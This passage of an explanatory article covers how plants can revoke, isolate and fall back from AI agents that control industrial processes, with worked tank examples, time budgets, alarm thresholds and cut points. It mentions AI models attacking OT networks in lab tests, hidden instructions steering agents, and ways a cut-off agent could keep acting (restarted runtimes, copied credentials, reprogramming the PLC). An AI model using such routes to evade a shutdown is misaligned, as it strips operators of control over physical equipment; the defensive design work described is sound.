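# Cutting off an AI agent in industrial control without disrupting the process: revocation, isolation and fallback

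## What is involved in removing an AI agent from a running industrial process?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor or drive physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the valves of a refinery. For decades, fixed programs supervised by people have done most of this work. More recently, some plants have given part of it to AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools or commands. An operator will eventually want to remove one of these agents, perhaps because it has started to behave oddly or because someone may have broken into it. In an office, removing an agent mostly means closing an account, but in a plant the physical process continues after the account is closed. If the agent was controlling a tank's outlet valve, for example, liquid keeps flowing into the tank and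 something else has to control the valve.

### The layers of a control system

Sensors measure quantities such as level, pressure and temperature, and actuators (valves, motors, heaters) change them. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats one short cycle for as long as it runs, connects the two. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into lasting physical effects, describes a cycle in which the PLC reads the sensors, runs its control logic using stored values and the operator's settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process's response becomes the input to the next cycle, forming what engineers call a closed loop. In many loops, a person supplies only the setpoint (the target value), and the controller determines the valve position.

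Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the many loops of one plant, and a supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) does a similar job, typically for equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline. Both give operators their screens and alarms. Together these fixed loops and programs make up conventional automation, the control that runs a process without AI. A safety instrumented system (SIS) brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers keep it separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in them does not disable it too.

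In a small example plant, a tank with a floor area of 20 m² normally holds liquid to a level of 2.0 m. Liquid flows in at 0.10 m³/s. The outlet valve passes 0.20 m³/s when fully open, and its flow is proportional to its opening, so at 50% open it balances the inflow and the level stays constant. The level changes at (0.10 − 0.20u)/20 metres per second, where u is the valve opening from 0 to 1. A safety trip acts if the level reaches 3.0 m. An AI agent sets the valve opening, and a conventional level controller in the PLC is on standby to do the same job.

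Engineers often order the layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the equipment up to the business networks. The version in the table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the example plant |
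|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, outlet valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC with its standby level controller |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The screen that shows the level |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, historians (databases of past readings) | The record of levels and flows |
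| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | The delivery schedule |

The agencies place predictive machine-learning models mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent's level greatly affects how it can be removed. An agent in a business network or a vendor's cloud has to reach the valve through several networks, and an operator could cut it off by closing any of them, but this would not work for an agent running inside the controller.

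### Advice, commands and control logic

The agent's authority matters more. Suppose first that the agent in the example plant could only advise, putting "open the valve to 55%" on a screen and leaving the decision to the operator. Removing it would deprive the operator of a recommendation, but the control loop would keep running. The loss is larger where people have stopped looking for themselves. CISA and its partners list overreliance among the risks, since operators may miss safety-related information that the AI has missed.

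An agent with authority over setpoints might raise a level controller's setpoint from 2.0 m to 2.2 m. If the agent is then cut off, the controller keeps holding 2.2 m. The immediate risk is fairly low because the control loop stays closed and only the setpoint can become outdated. Problems can still arise later if conditions change and nobody updates the setpoint.

The agent as defined for the tank has more authority than that. It writes the valve opening directly, so it is the controller. Once it is removed, nothing corrects the valve until something else takes over.

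If an agent can change control logic, the program inside the PLC, cutting its access prevents further edits, but the PLC keeps running the edits already made. The person removing the agent therefore also has to compare the program with a known good version and restore that version if necessary. Having passed ordinary acceptance checks is a weak reason to leave a suspect agent's code running. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written PLC programs against simulated machines in 100 synthetic tasks from motion control and material handling. Some programs that had passed a common check of their format and their inputs and outputs still failed the task or broke a safety condition. These were simulations, and no plant engineer reviewed the programs, so the results are limited evidence of how often reviewed programs fail.

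### Which agents are in real plants

Most AI agents in industrial plants have an advisory role. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), by two engineers at the automation firm ACS, puts most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents watch conditions, flag anomalies and leave the decision to a person. Judging by the vendor's announcement in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the troubleshooting agents that ControlRooms launched in September 2026 are also of this kind, since they detect production problems and help plant staff resolve them.

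Executives give a more optimistic account in a survey by the automation supplier Schneider Electric, reported in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* The 400 executives placed energy and chemical companies at an average of 3.52 on a five-point scale of autonomy. But a plant reaches level 3 when its automation recognises defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits. Conventional automation can do that, so we can learn very little about AI agents from the average. The same article quotes a software supplier whose customers still work with paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

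The best-documented agent with direct authority over a process runs at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, gave at a 2026 conference for users of Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the system. Conventional controllers had not fully solved the problem of holding the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The engineers trained a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error, on a simulator built from plant data. For six months the model only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. Then, in January and February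 2022, it controlled the valves itself for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Sakura said it had since run in routine production for more than four years and used about 40% less steam than manual control.

Chemical Processing dates the formal adoption to March 2023, and a Yokogawa consultant told the magazine in December 2025 that the system was still running. All of this comes from the customer and the supplier, and Yokogawa supported Control Global's coverage. The long service seems solid, but there is more reason for caution about the 40% figure because it depends on how well the operators were doing before.

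Other deployments are less well documented. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents built on the same algorithm directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The system has been commissioned, but its reported savings (10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gas) were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, reports that it deployed RoboWell, an autonomous well-control system, at its offshore NASR field in 2024 and plans to extend it to more than 500 wells. In oil refining, an article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes agents that generate new setpoints every few minutes in a closed loop. Tan (2026), who wrote it, is a consultant at Imubit, which sells such systems, so the article is best read as a vendor's claim that the method is in use.

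Honeywell's work with the petrochemical company Borouge International is a pilot on a real plant, but it could easily be mistaken for a deployment. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the head of Honeywell's automation business speaks of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production". The same announcement calls the work at Borouge's Ruwais site a live proof of concept and says the company is still assessing whether to scale it up.

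Agents that write control logic have spread quickly, but they work in the engineering office, away from the running process. Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code and builds operator screens, in April 2026 after pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. In November Siemens extended it to a control system common in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries, and the chemical company BASF was among the first to test the extension. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from ABB's research centre that draws control logic from written requirements. It got 98.6% of the connections right in 65 test cases, and ABB is building it into its commercial tools. Emerson announced agents for its engineering and production software in December 2026 (Cassels, 2026, *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*).

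None of these accounts describes an agent that rewrites the logic of a running plant without a person in between, and Krans and Idzikowski treat that as a longer-term prospect. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, where the supplier names the method, the agents that write to the process are reinforcement-learning controllers trained for one job. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a research system in which language-model agents send commands to equipment. It connects the agents to a digital twin, a software counterpart of the equipment, and passes their commands to automation modules. Four years' experience of running a narrow controller may not carry over to a language-model agent, which can take a much wider range of actions.

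### Three actions that "switching it off" runs together

An operator who says "switch it off" may mean revocation, isolation or fallback. Revocation ends the agent's permission and its practical ability to act, including through sessions that are already open. Isolation closes the network paths between one zone (a group of assets with shared security needs) and everything outside it. Fallback is the control arrangement that takes over once the agent is removed. Any one of them can occur without the others, and the tank example shows the results.

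Suppose the operator revokes the agent's access with no fallback in place. The level has dipped to 1.8 m, and the agent has just closed the valve to 40% to bring it back up. After the revocation, the valve stays at 40%. Outflow is 0.08 m³/s against an inflow of 0.10 m³/s, so the level rises by 1 mm every second. It passes 2.0 m after 200 seconds, where the agent would have opened the valve again, and reaches the trip at 3.0 m twenty minutes after the cut. The agent's last command was correct when sent, but became wrong because no later command reopened the valve.

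The SIS would trip at 3.0 m, but a trip is itself a disruption, and it uses up the last layer of protection on a fault that a simple level controller could have handled. That trip also doesn't protect against a falling level. If the agent had been draining the tank from 2.2 m with the valve at 60%, the frozen valve would have emptied it in about 37 minutes.

Fallback without revocation leaves two controllers commanding the same valve. If the level controller starts up and sends the valve to 50% while the agent still has a live session and sends it to 40%, the valve follows the most recent command. Whether isolation alone works depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on a server in the same zone as the PLC, closing the zone's borders leaves both the agent and the valve inside. If it runs outside the site, isolation cuts it off, but so does any ordinary network fault. Abu Dhabi Media Office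 describes RoboWell's algorithms as cloud-based. A well that depends on such an agent needs a fallback that can cope with a lost connection on a normal working day.

Stopping an agent is sometimes safe. Siemens's engineering agent works in an environment separate from the running plant, and engineers decide which of its changes go into production. If they stop it in the middle of a task, they lose some hours of drafting but the process is unaffected, although code they have already approved and loaded could still affect it. At the Yokkaichi column, operators can stop the AI and return to the DCS, whose alarms and interlocks stay active throughout, so the agent's absence should not by itself cause an accident. But the DCS never fully managed those two valves. Before the agent, a person adjusted them about every 15 minutes. After a cut, a person has to do so again, and may be out of practice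 after four years of not needing to. Plants in general have little reason to be confident that they can run by hand for long. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15% of 696 industrial practitioners surveyed by the training institute SANS said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, although the question concerned losing the central control system, which is more serious than losing one agent.

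### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published the main official guidance on this subject on 3 December 2025, jointly with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a summary the same day, NSA (2025) named fail-safe mechanisms as one of the main mitigations, along with integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

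For fallback, the agencies tell owners and operators to ensure that failsafe mechanisms return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Either the tank's standby controller or a person who can work the valve would meet that requirement. The agencies also want thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, and they leave the choice of those limits to the plant. Finally, they ask operators to add the new failure states, including how to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing functional safety and incident response procedures. This last request may matter most in practice, because it puts the removal of an agent into the procedures that staff already use in an emergency.

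Vendors increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, sometimes in a form that needs an internet connection to work. The guidance from CISA and its partners also advises buyers to specify in their contracts when AI features can be disabled or enabled, "with control given to the operator". The term is ambiguous, because elsewhere in the guidance "operators" often means the companies that run critical infrastructure. A contract could therefore give the company the right to disable AI features without giving the person on shift any means of doing so.

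The agencies are wary of the kind of agent that runs at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. They recommend limiting, though not banning, active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice. The rule-based bounds that ENEOS put around its model are arguably one way of following this recommendation.

The agencies say less about isolation and revocation. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that an AI system has no standing access into it. Such designs would make many agents easy to cut off, but they do not help with an agent whose purpose is to write to a valve. The agencies also ask that logs record the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Operators need that distinct identity to cut off one agent and nothing else. The agencies do not discuss how to end sessions that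 are already open.

According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations. It also sets no time limit for stopping an agent or for completing the return to conventional control. The agencies come closest when they note that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, which vary significantly by sector and matter more when the AI takes an active part in control. That variation is a fair reason not to set a single limit for dams and gas plants alike. But with no limit at all, a company whose failsafe took an hour to act could still claim to have followed the guidance. In the tank example, with the valve stuck at 40%, the tank would have tripped forty minutes before that failsafe acted.

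## How quickly must an agent be cut off, and who or what should give the order?

The joint guidance of December 2025 sets no time limit for removing an agent, so each plant has to work one out from its own equipment. Engineers start from the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Suppose the agent wrongly closes the outlet of the example tank. Liquid still arrives at 0.10 m³/s and none leaves, so the level rises at 0.10/20 = 0.005 m/s. Starting from 2.0 m, it reaches the 3.0 m trip after 200 seconds.

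Strictly, the process safety time extends past the trip to the overflow. But the SIS needs the time between the trip and the overflow to act, and the operator wants to avoid both, so plans should use 200 seconds.

### A budget of 200 seconds

A response has four stages, and together they must take less time than the level takes to reach the trip:

detection + decision + cut latency + handover < 200 seconds

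Detection lasts from the agent's wrong command until a person notices a problem or a monitor flags it, and decision lasts from then until someone or something orders the cut. Cut latency is the time from that order until the last time a command from the agent takes effect. If the agent's account closes within a second of the order but a queued command reaches the valve after half a minute, the cut latency is half a minute. Handover ends when the standby level controller has opened the valve far enough to stop the level rising.

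| Stage | Quick response | With a five-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 s | 60 s |
| Decision | 30 s | 300 s |
| Cut latency | 35 s | 35 s |
| Handover | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 135 s | 405 s |
| Result | Level peaks near 2.68 m | Tank trips while the approval is pending |

With the other stages fixed, the decision can take at most 95 seconds, and that leaves no margin at all.

The quick response has 65 seconds to spare only under normal conditions. If the inflow were 50% higher, the level would reach the trip in 133 seconds, and the 135-second response would be too late. If the level were already at 2.5 m when the agent closed the valve, the tank would trip after 100 seconds. The plant must therefore base the time budget on the worst conditions in which it lets the agent work. Restricting the agent to a narrower range of conditions is one way to gain time.

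Other failures are much slower. With the outlet at 40%, the level takes 1,000 seconds to climb from 2.0 m to the trip point, and even the response with a five-minute approval would finish in less than half that time. A plant could sensibly keep its approval step for slow failures if the operator can tell from the rate of rise whether a failure is slow.

### Commands that arrive before the cut takes effect

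An agent that sends a command every 2 seconds gets about 17 more through during a cut latency of 35 seconds. The damage they do depends on how far each one can move the valve. If the limit is three percentage points per command, 17 commands are enough to take the valve from 50% open to fully closed, and halving the cut latency would roughly halve the damage. If one command can close the valve fully, halving the latency would make little difference, because the first command to get through could do all the damage.

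A single command can sometimes do harm before any response could finish. When the tank level is 2.95 m, closing the outlet trips the tank in 10 seconds, which is less than the cut latency alone. Connecting a generator to the grid while the two are out of step can damage the machine in a fraction of a second. Adding the wrong ingredient to a batch may take longer, but nobody can take it out again. A faster cut would not help in these cases because the harmful command has already arrived. Either something between the agent and the equipment has to limit what one command can do, or the agent should not have that command.

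A plant should list the commands its agent can send and estimate how long each would take to cause harm if it were wrong. Cutting the agent off faster is worthwhile only for commands whose harm builds up over many commands or over minutes.

### How fast attackers and defenders have been

The 35 seconds in the budget comes from an AI laboratory, OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how it contains its most advanced models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of the order. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

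This is a useful order of magnitude for a large computing system, but it isn't an industrial figure. It covers the time from the order until the model stops producing output, so it excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide to act. In a plant, commands that the agent has already sent could still be on their way to a valve when the model stops. OpenAI's figure also doesn't include a handover, because a halted research job doesn't leave a tank filling. A plant that blocks the agent's commands close to the PLC may well do better than 35 seconds, but it has to measure its own figure.

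The best-known industrial figures for attack speed come from Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence contractor that sells cyber security services, which tested frontier AI models as attackers in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromise at the network's perimeter to an industrial control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) includes the manipulation of equipment in the same 16 minutes. Townsend's account would give a plant 16 minutes before the attacker reached its controllers, but equipment would already have moved by then if Daws is right.

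Either way, the figure comes from a laboratory exercise by a company that sells defences, and real plants vary considerably in how well they separate their networks. If the figure is roughly right, an alert at the perimeter would leave about 960 seconds, enough for a five-minute approval. But this assumes an outsider who still has to reach the controls. An attacker who takes over the tank's own agent already has its access to the valve, so the 200 seconds start with the first bad command.

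Defenders can be far slower than the budget assumes. Booz Allen's magazine article *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research for one of the company's own products, which simulates AI-powered attackers. A traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert on a computer to the incident commander's approval. The automated attacker took control of the whole domain in six minutes, long before that approval. "Domain" suggests an office network, and the comparison helps sell the product, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But a 45-minute approval chain is quite plausible, and for the tank that is more than 13 times the whole budget. A plant that sends its cut orders through the corporate security team should time that route before relying on it.

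### Official documents set no target in seconds

No standard or regulator appears to have set a target in seconds for cutting off an AI agent. The closest industrial practice is the method in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, which has plants specify a response time for each safety function so that it acts within the process safety time. The response time depends on the hazard, as in the tank's budget, but the standard covers safety functions and was not written for AI agents.

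In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (the standards institute), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. They recommend mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", but give no time limit. The advice is voluntary and is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents, though they say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

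The agencies' definition of a control incident fits a plant badly. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction, such as unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. It excludes actions that an attacker induces with hidden instructions, because the agencies count those as instructed. The distinction helps investigators later, but an operator who sees the outlet close during the 200 seconds can't tell whether an attacker steered the agent, and needs the same cut in either case.

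The European Union's AI Act comes closer to imposing a legal duty to provide a stop. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires robustness, which providers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article sets a time limit for stopping. A stop button without a fallback would probably not meet the "safe state" requirement, because a tank, for example, could keep filling after the agent stopped.

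These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent at a waterworks could therefore come under the 2027 date if it counts as a safety component, but the list may not cover one in a chemical plant.

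### What should trigger a cut

The budget allows 60 seconds for detection. Whether a plant achieves that depends on what it uses as a trigger.

The simplest trigger is a limit on the process itself, which also adapts to the speed of the failure. An alarm set at a level of 2.3 m sounds 60 seconds after the outlet closes. If the inflow is 50% higher, it sounds after 40 seconds, and the whole response takes 115 of the 133 seconds available. A fixed 60-second delay would be too slow in that case. With the outlet at 40%, the alarm takes 300 seconds to sound, but 700 seconds then remain.

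The same arithmetic gives the highest useful alarm level. Decision, cut and handover take 75 seconds, during which the level rises by 0.375 m under normal inflow, so the alarm must sound by the time the level reaches 2.625 m. With a five-minute approval, it would have to sound at 1.275 m, which is well below the normal operating level, so no alarm setting could make such a slow approval chain workable.

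Crossing a process limit doesn't reveal the cause, though. A blocked outlet pipe raises the level just as a rogue agent does, and in that case cutting off the agent achieves nothing, because the pipe is still blocked when the standby controller takes over. The limit also depends on an accurate reading, so an attacker who can falsify the level signal can keep the alarm from sounding.

Behavioural alarms monitor the agent's commands instead of the tank. One might sound whenever the agent commands an outlet opening below 30% while the level is at or above 2.0 m. It would catch the wrong command within about 2 seconds, leaving more than two and a half minutes for the decision. But an agent may have a good reason for an odd command, such as closing the outlet because the unit downstream is about to shut. Plants install AI agents partly to find settings that a simple controller would miss, and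 a monitor that compares the agent with a simple controller will tend to flag those settings.

Security alerts can come earlier still, before the agent has sent anything harmful. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists warning signs that include bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Defenders can't tell from any of these whether the valve is in danger. Someone still has to connect a strange login on a server with a tank whose level looks normal, and this is often the slow part.

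The operator's button is the only trigger whose conditions don't have to be defined in advance. An experienced operator may notice that the agent is "hunting", moving the valve back and forth for no visible reason, long before any limit is reached. But the operator may be dealing with a pump on the other side of the plant, so the design should include the button without relying on it for the 200-second case.

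### How sure must anyone be?

Most alarms leave doubt about whether the agent really is compromised. Let p be the probability that it is, C the cost of a needless cut, and L the loss that a cut averts when the agent really is compromised. Waiting costs pL on average. Cutting costs (1 − p)C on average, because the cut is needless only when the agent is sound. Cutting is the cheaper choice when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

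p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a needless cut of the tank's agent costs $20,000 in staff time and less efficient running, while a compromise would cost $2 million in damage and lost production. The two choices have equal expected costs when the probability of compromise is 20,000/2,020,000, or about 1%. The operator should cut off the agent above that threshold, even if it is 98.9% likely to be uncompromised.

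Many people will find this uncomfortable, and the rule does rest on assumptions that can fail:

- The cut works in time. If it averts the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 2%. If it always comes too late, no probability justifies it.
- The fallback works. If a cut were likely to upset the process, a needless one might cost $500,000, and the threshold would rise to 20%. A plant with a poor fallback thus has a reason to hesitate just when hesitation is dangerous.
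- There are only two choices, cut now or never. In practice the operator may be able to wait 20 seconds and learn more.
- The plant treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $20,000. Where people could die, few plants would, and putting a price on L becomes the difficult part.

The least reliable number is usually p, the probability that the agent is compromised. Suppose a compromise begins once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. A monitor checks once an hour, catches 99% of compromises and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. Over 100,000 hours it produces about 100 false alarms and one true one, so the probability of compromise after any single alarm is only about 1%. If the plant cut the agent off at every alarm, it would spend about $2 million on needless cuts for every $2 million it saved.

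This monitor is almost exactly at the threshold, so the rule gives no clear answer. Operators on shift would get about nine false alarms a year and might not see a true one in a decade, so they would very likely learn to ignore the monitor.

If an operator, or a second monitor with different inputs, can dismiss nine out of ten false alarms without dismissing the true ones, about ten false alarms remain for each true one. A confirmed alarm then has about a 9% chance of being true, well above the threshold. This second check is the best use of the 30 seconds of decision time. A second monitor that reads the same data as the first would add much less, because the two would tend to make the same errors.

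The threshold also depends on the action. Closing a whole zone's network connections unnecessarily may disturb ten other systems and cost $200,000, so the threshold for isolating the zone is about 9% if it averts the same loss. Revoking one agent's access costs less, so an operator can justify it on weaker evidence. It makes sense to revoke access first and isolate the zone if the evidence gets stronger, unless the alert suggests that the attacker already controls more than the agent.

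### Automatic cuts and human orders

Computers can clearly apply such a rule faster than people, but it is less clear how well they apply it. The most relevant experiment is from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained software to defend a small emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. The software can't observe the attacker, but every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network traffic and chooses whether to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and renews its credentials.

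The researchers gave each outcome a penalty. A corrupted tank incurs 10 points in every period, while resetting a tank's process incurs 3 and resetting a computer incurs 2. For comparison, they built a threshold strategy that multiplies the probability of each bad state by its penalty and resets when the result exceeds the penalty for resetting. For a tank's process, that means resetting when the probability is above 30%. This strategy is closely related to the rule C/(C + L). The threshold is 30% because the penalty for a corrupted tank is only about three times the penalty for a reset, whereas the ratio in the example plant is 100 to one.

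In simulation, the best learned strategy consistently beat the threshold strategy. This may be partly because the threshold strategy is based only on the present period, whereas the learned strategy also factors in what the attacker may do next. Le and Stadler then tested the learned strategy on the emulated plant against three kinds of attacker, including one that changed its path after a reset. It performed nearly as well as a defender with a full view of the attack.

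The result is encouraging for automatic decisions based on poor data, but it is weak evidence for automatic cuts in a working plant. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the best strategy relies on a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant would not have. The study did not test other network layouts or kinds of attack, and it left operational safety, the largest gap for a plant, to later work. A reset can interrupt the process, yet the 3-point penalty is the same whether the tank level is steady or close to its limit. In the example tank, a 60-second interruption would do no harm with the outlet at 50%, but it would raise the level by 0.3 m with the outlet closed.

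Automatic cuts have another weakness that the experiment did not cover, which is that an attacker who learns what triggers a cut can set it off on purpose. If each needless cut costs $20,000, an attacker could sabotage the plant with little effort by provoking one every night. This is another reason to use a fallback that makes needless cuts nearly harmless.

CISA's latest advice relies on people to contain intrusions. Its alert of 30 November 2026 tells organisations to designate authorised users to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The alert reports numerous intrusions in the United States, some of them in critical infrastructure, by attackers using AI agents to work faster and on a larger scale. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reads the alert as a call for speed, but it contains no time target. The alert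 is about attackers' agents, so it applies to a plant's own agent only by extension.

The advice still fits the tank well. With preapproval, people decide months before an incident when a cut would be justified. During the incident, the operator only has to recognise the situation, which can take 30 seconds. Ringing a manager who has to ring someone else can easily take five minutes.

In October CISA had endorsed a more automatic approach in practices it wrote with NIST and NSA, which call for a policy of intended responses to defined scenarios and for infrastructure that enforces it automatically. The difference probably reflects the setting, since a needless cut in a plant can disturb equipment and people, while a needless halt to a training run wastes computing time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a compromise between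 the two approaches at OpenAI, where staff have 30 minutes after monitoring flags a process to confirm that the alert is false. If they can't, the process halts.

The arrangement is good, but thirty minutes is much too long for the tank. Suppose instead that the alarm at 2.3 m starts a 30-second countdown. The operator can cut the agent off at once, or cancel the countdown after checking the level and the agent's recent commands. If nobody acts, the cut goes ahead and the response still finishes in 135 seconds. An absent or overloaded operator then leads to a needless cut at worst, whereas if the cut required approval, the same absence would end in a trip.

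A countdown would not suit every process. Where the fallback is a person at a hand valve, an unnoticed cut leaves nobody in control, so the countdown should run only if someone has confirmed they are ready. Where harm follows within a few seconds, there is no time for a countdown and the cut has to be fully automatic. When a security alert is vague and the process is running normally, it is usually better to give a person a few minutes to decide than to rely on a timer.

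Whatever the trigger, the operator on shift needs the authority to order the cut without asking anyone. With a threshold near 1%, most well-judged cuts will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a manager reprimands an operator for one of these cuts, this effectively raises C for everyone else on the rota, and the next operator will wait longer to order one.

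## How can one agent's access be ended within seconds?

Detection, decision and handover use 100 of the example tank's 200 seconds, so the cutoff has to take effect within the other 100. Most of the work has to be done in advance, so that the operator can single out one agent and something between that agent and the valve can block its commands.

### An identity of its own

Many companies can't single out an agent. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November survey of 214 corporate leaders, two-thirds of whom couldn't cut off an agent in one step. At most of their companies, an agent can sign in with the credentials of the person it works for. Most of the companies also use three or more sign-in methods, so the same agent may appear under a different name in each system. Zorz gives no separate figures for industrial plants.

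Suppose the agent at the tank borrows an engineer's identity by working inside a session that the engineer also uses to adjust the inflow pump. The operator can't cut off the agent without ending the session, which also locks out the engineer, who may be the person who should take over the valve. The logs record both under the engineer's name, so it is hard to establish afterwards which of them closed the outlet.

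Sharing a service account (an account for software) has a similar effect. If the agent shares one with the historian and the delivery schedule, disabling the account cuts off all three. A needless cutoff then does more harm, so the operator would have to wait for better evidence before acting.

Disabling the borrowed account may not stop the agent, because the agent might also hold an API key (a long password that software uses to reach another system) and keep working through that. The agent therefore needs an identity that nothing else uses, and the plant needs a record of every credential attached to that identity.

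Someone has to keep that record current. According to Zorz, companies where each agent had a named owner were nearly three times as likely to have a one-move off switch. That doesn't prove that naming owners helps, since careful companies may do both. The head of NewCore, the vendor behind the survey, recommends issuing credentials only to agents that have an owner. The rule is sensible, but the owner of the tank's agent may be asleep when the outlet closes, so the operator on shift must be able to cut off the agent's access without the owner.

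Even a well-kept record will have gaps. Six in ten of the leaders who were confident they could list every agent at their company had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year. A gateway that accepts only identities in the record handles these gaps much better than one that refuses only identities on a blocklist.

### From the agent to the valve

The tank's agent might run as a program on a server at the site and use a model that a supplier hosts. Every 2 seconds this program, the agent runtime, sends the latest readings to the model and receives an answer such as "set the outlet to 48%". The runtime turns the answer into a command, attaches a credential and sends the command to the command gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent that all its commands to the plant must pass through. The gateway checks the credential and sends the command over the control network to the PLC, which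 moves the valve on its next cycle.

An operator could stop the command at any of six points on this route:

| Cut point | When commands stop | What else stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | When the runtime has used the answers it already has | Every agent on the same model account | Runtime, credentials, queued commands |
| Agent runtime | Within seconds, unless other software restarts it | Usually nothing | Credentials, sub-agents, queued commands |
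| Credential | Between a few seconds and the rest of the credential's life | Anything that shares the credential | Runtime, possibly open connections |
| Command gateway | At the next command | Nothing | Runtime, and any access that bypasses the gateway |
| Network path | At once, if the firewall also drops open connections | Other traffic on the same path | Runtime, credentials, anything on the PLC's side of the cut |
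| Controller | On the next PLC cycle | Nothing, if the agent's commands have their own input | Everything before the PLC |

Some new security products cut off an agent's access to its model. CrowdStrike, a security company, introduced an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026 that controls access to AI models. This kind of cutoff would stop the tank's agent from getting new answers, but a runtime that already held a plan of ten further steps could still carry them out. It would not stop an agent whose model runs inside the plant.

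Stopping the runtime is more direct, but many servers automatically restart a program that stops, so the agent could be running again within seconds. Its credentials also stay valid, and anyone who has copied them can keep using them.

The gateway is the best place for the main cut because it can refuse one agent's commands without affecting anyone else's, even if that agent's runtime is still active. If the gateway applies the order within a second, at most one more command gets through, compared with about 17 during the 35-second cut in the time budget.

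The controller (PLC) is a good place for a second, independent cutoff. Engineers can program the PLC to store the valve opening the agent requests in a separate memory location, and to copy it to the valve only while a switch on the operator's panel points to "agent". Turning the switch away from "agent" cuts off the agent on the PLC's next cycle and doesn't need a working network. Wiring the switch directly to the PLC is safer than using a software switch, which an attacker who can write to the PLC's memory could reverse. An agent with permission to change the control logic could still bypass a wired switch by reprogramming the PLC.

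### How a credential ends

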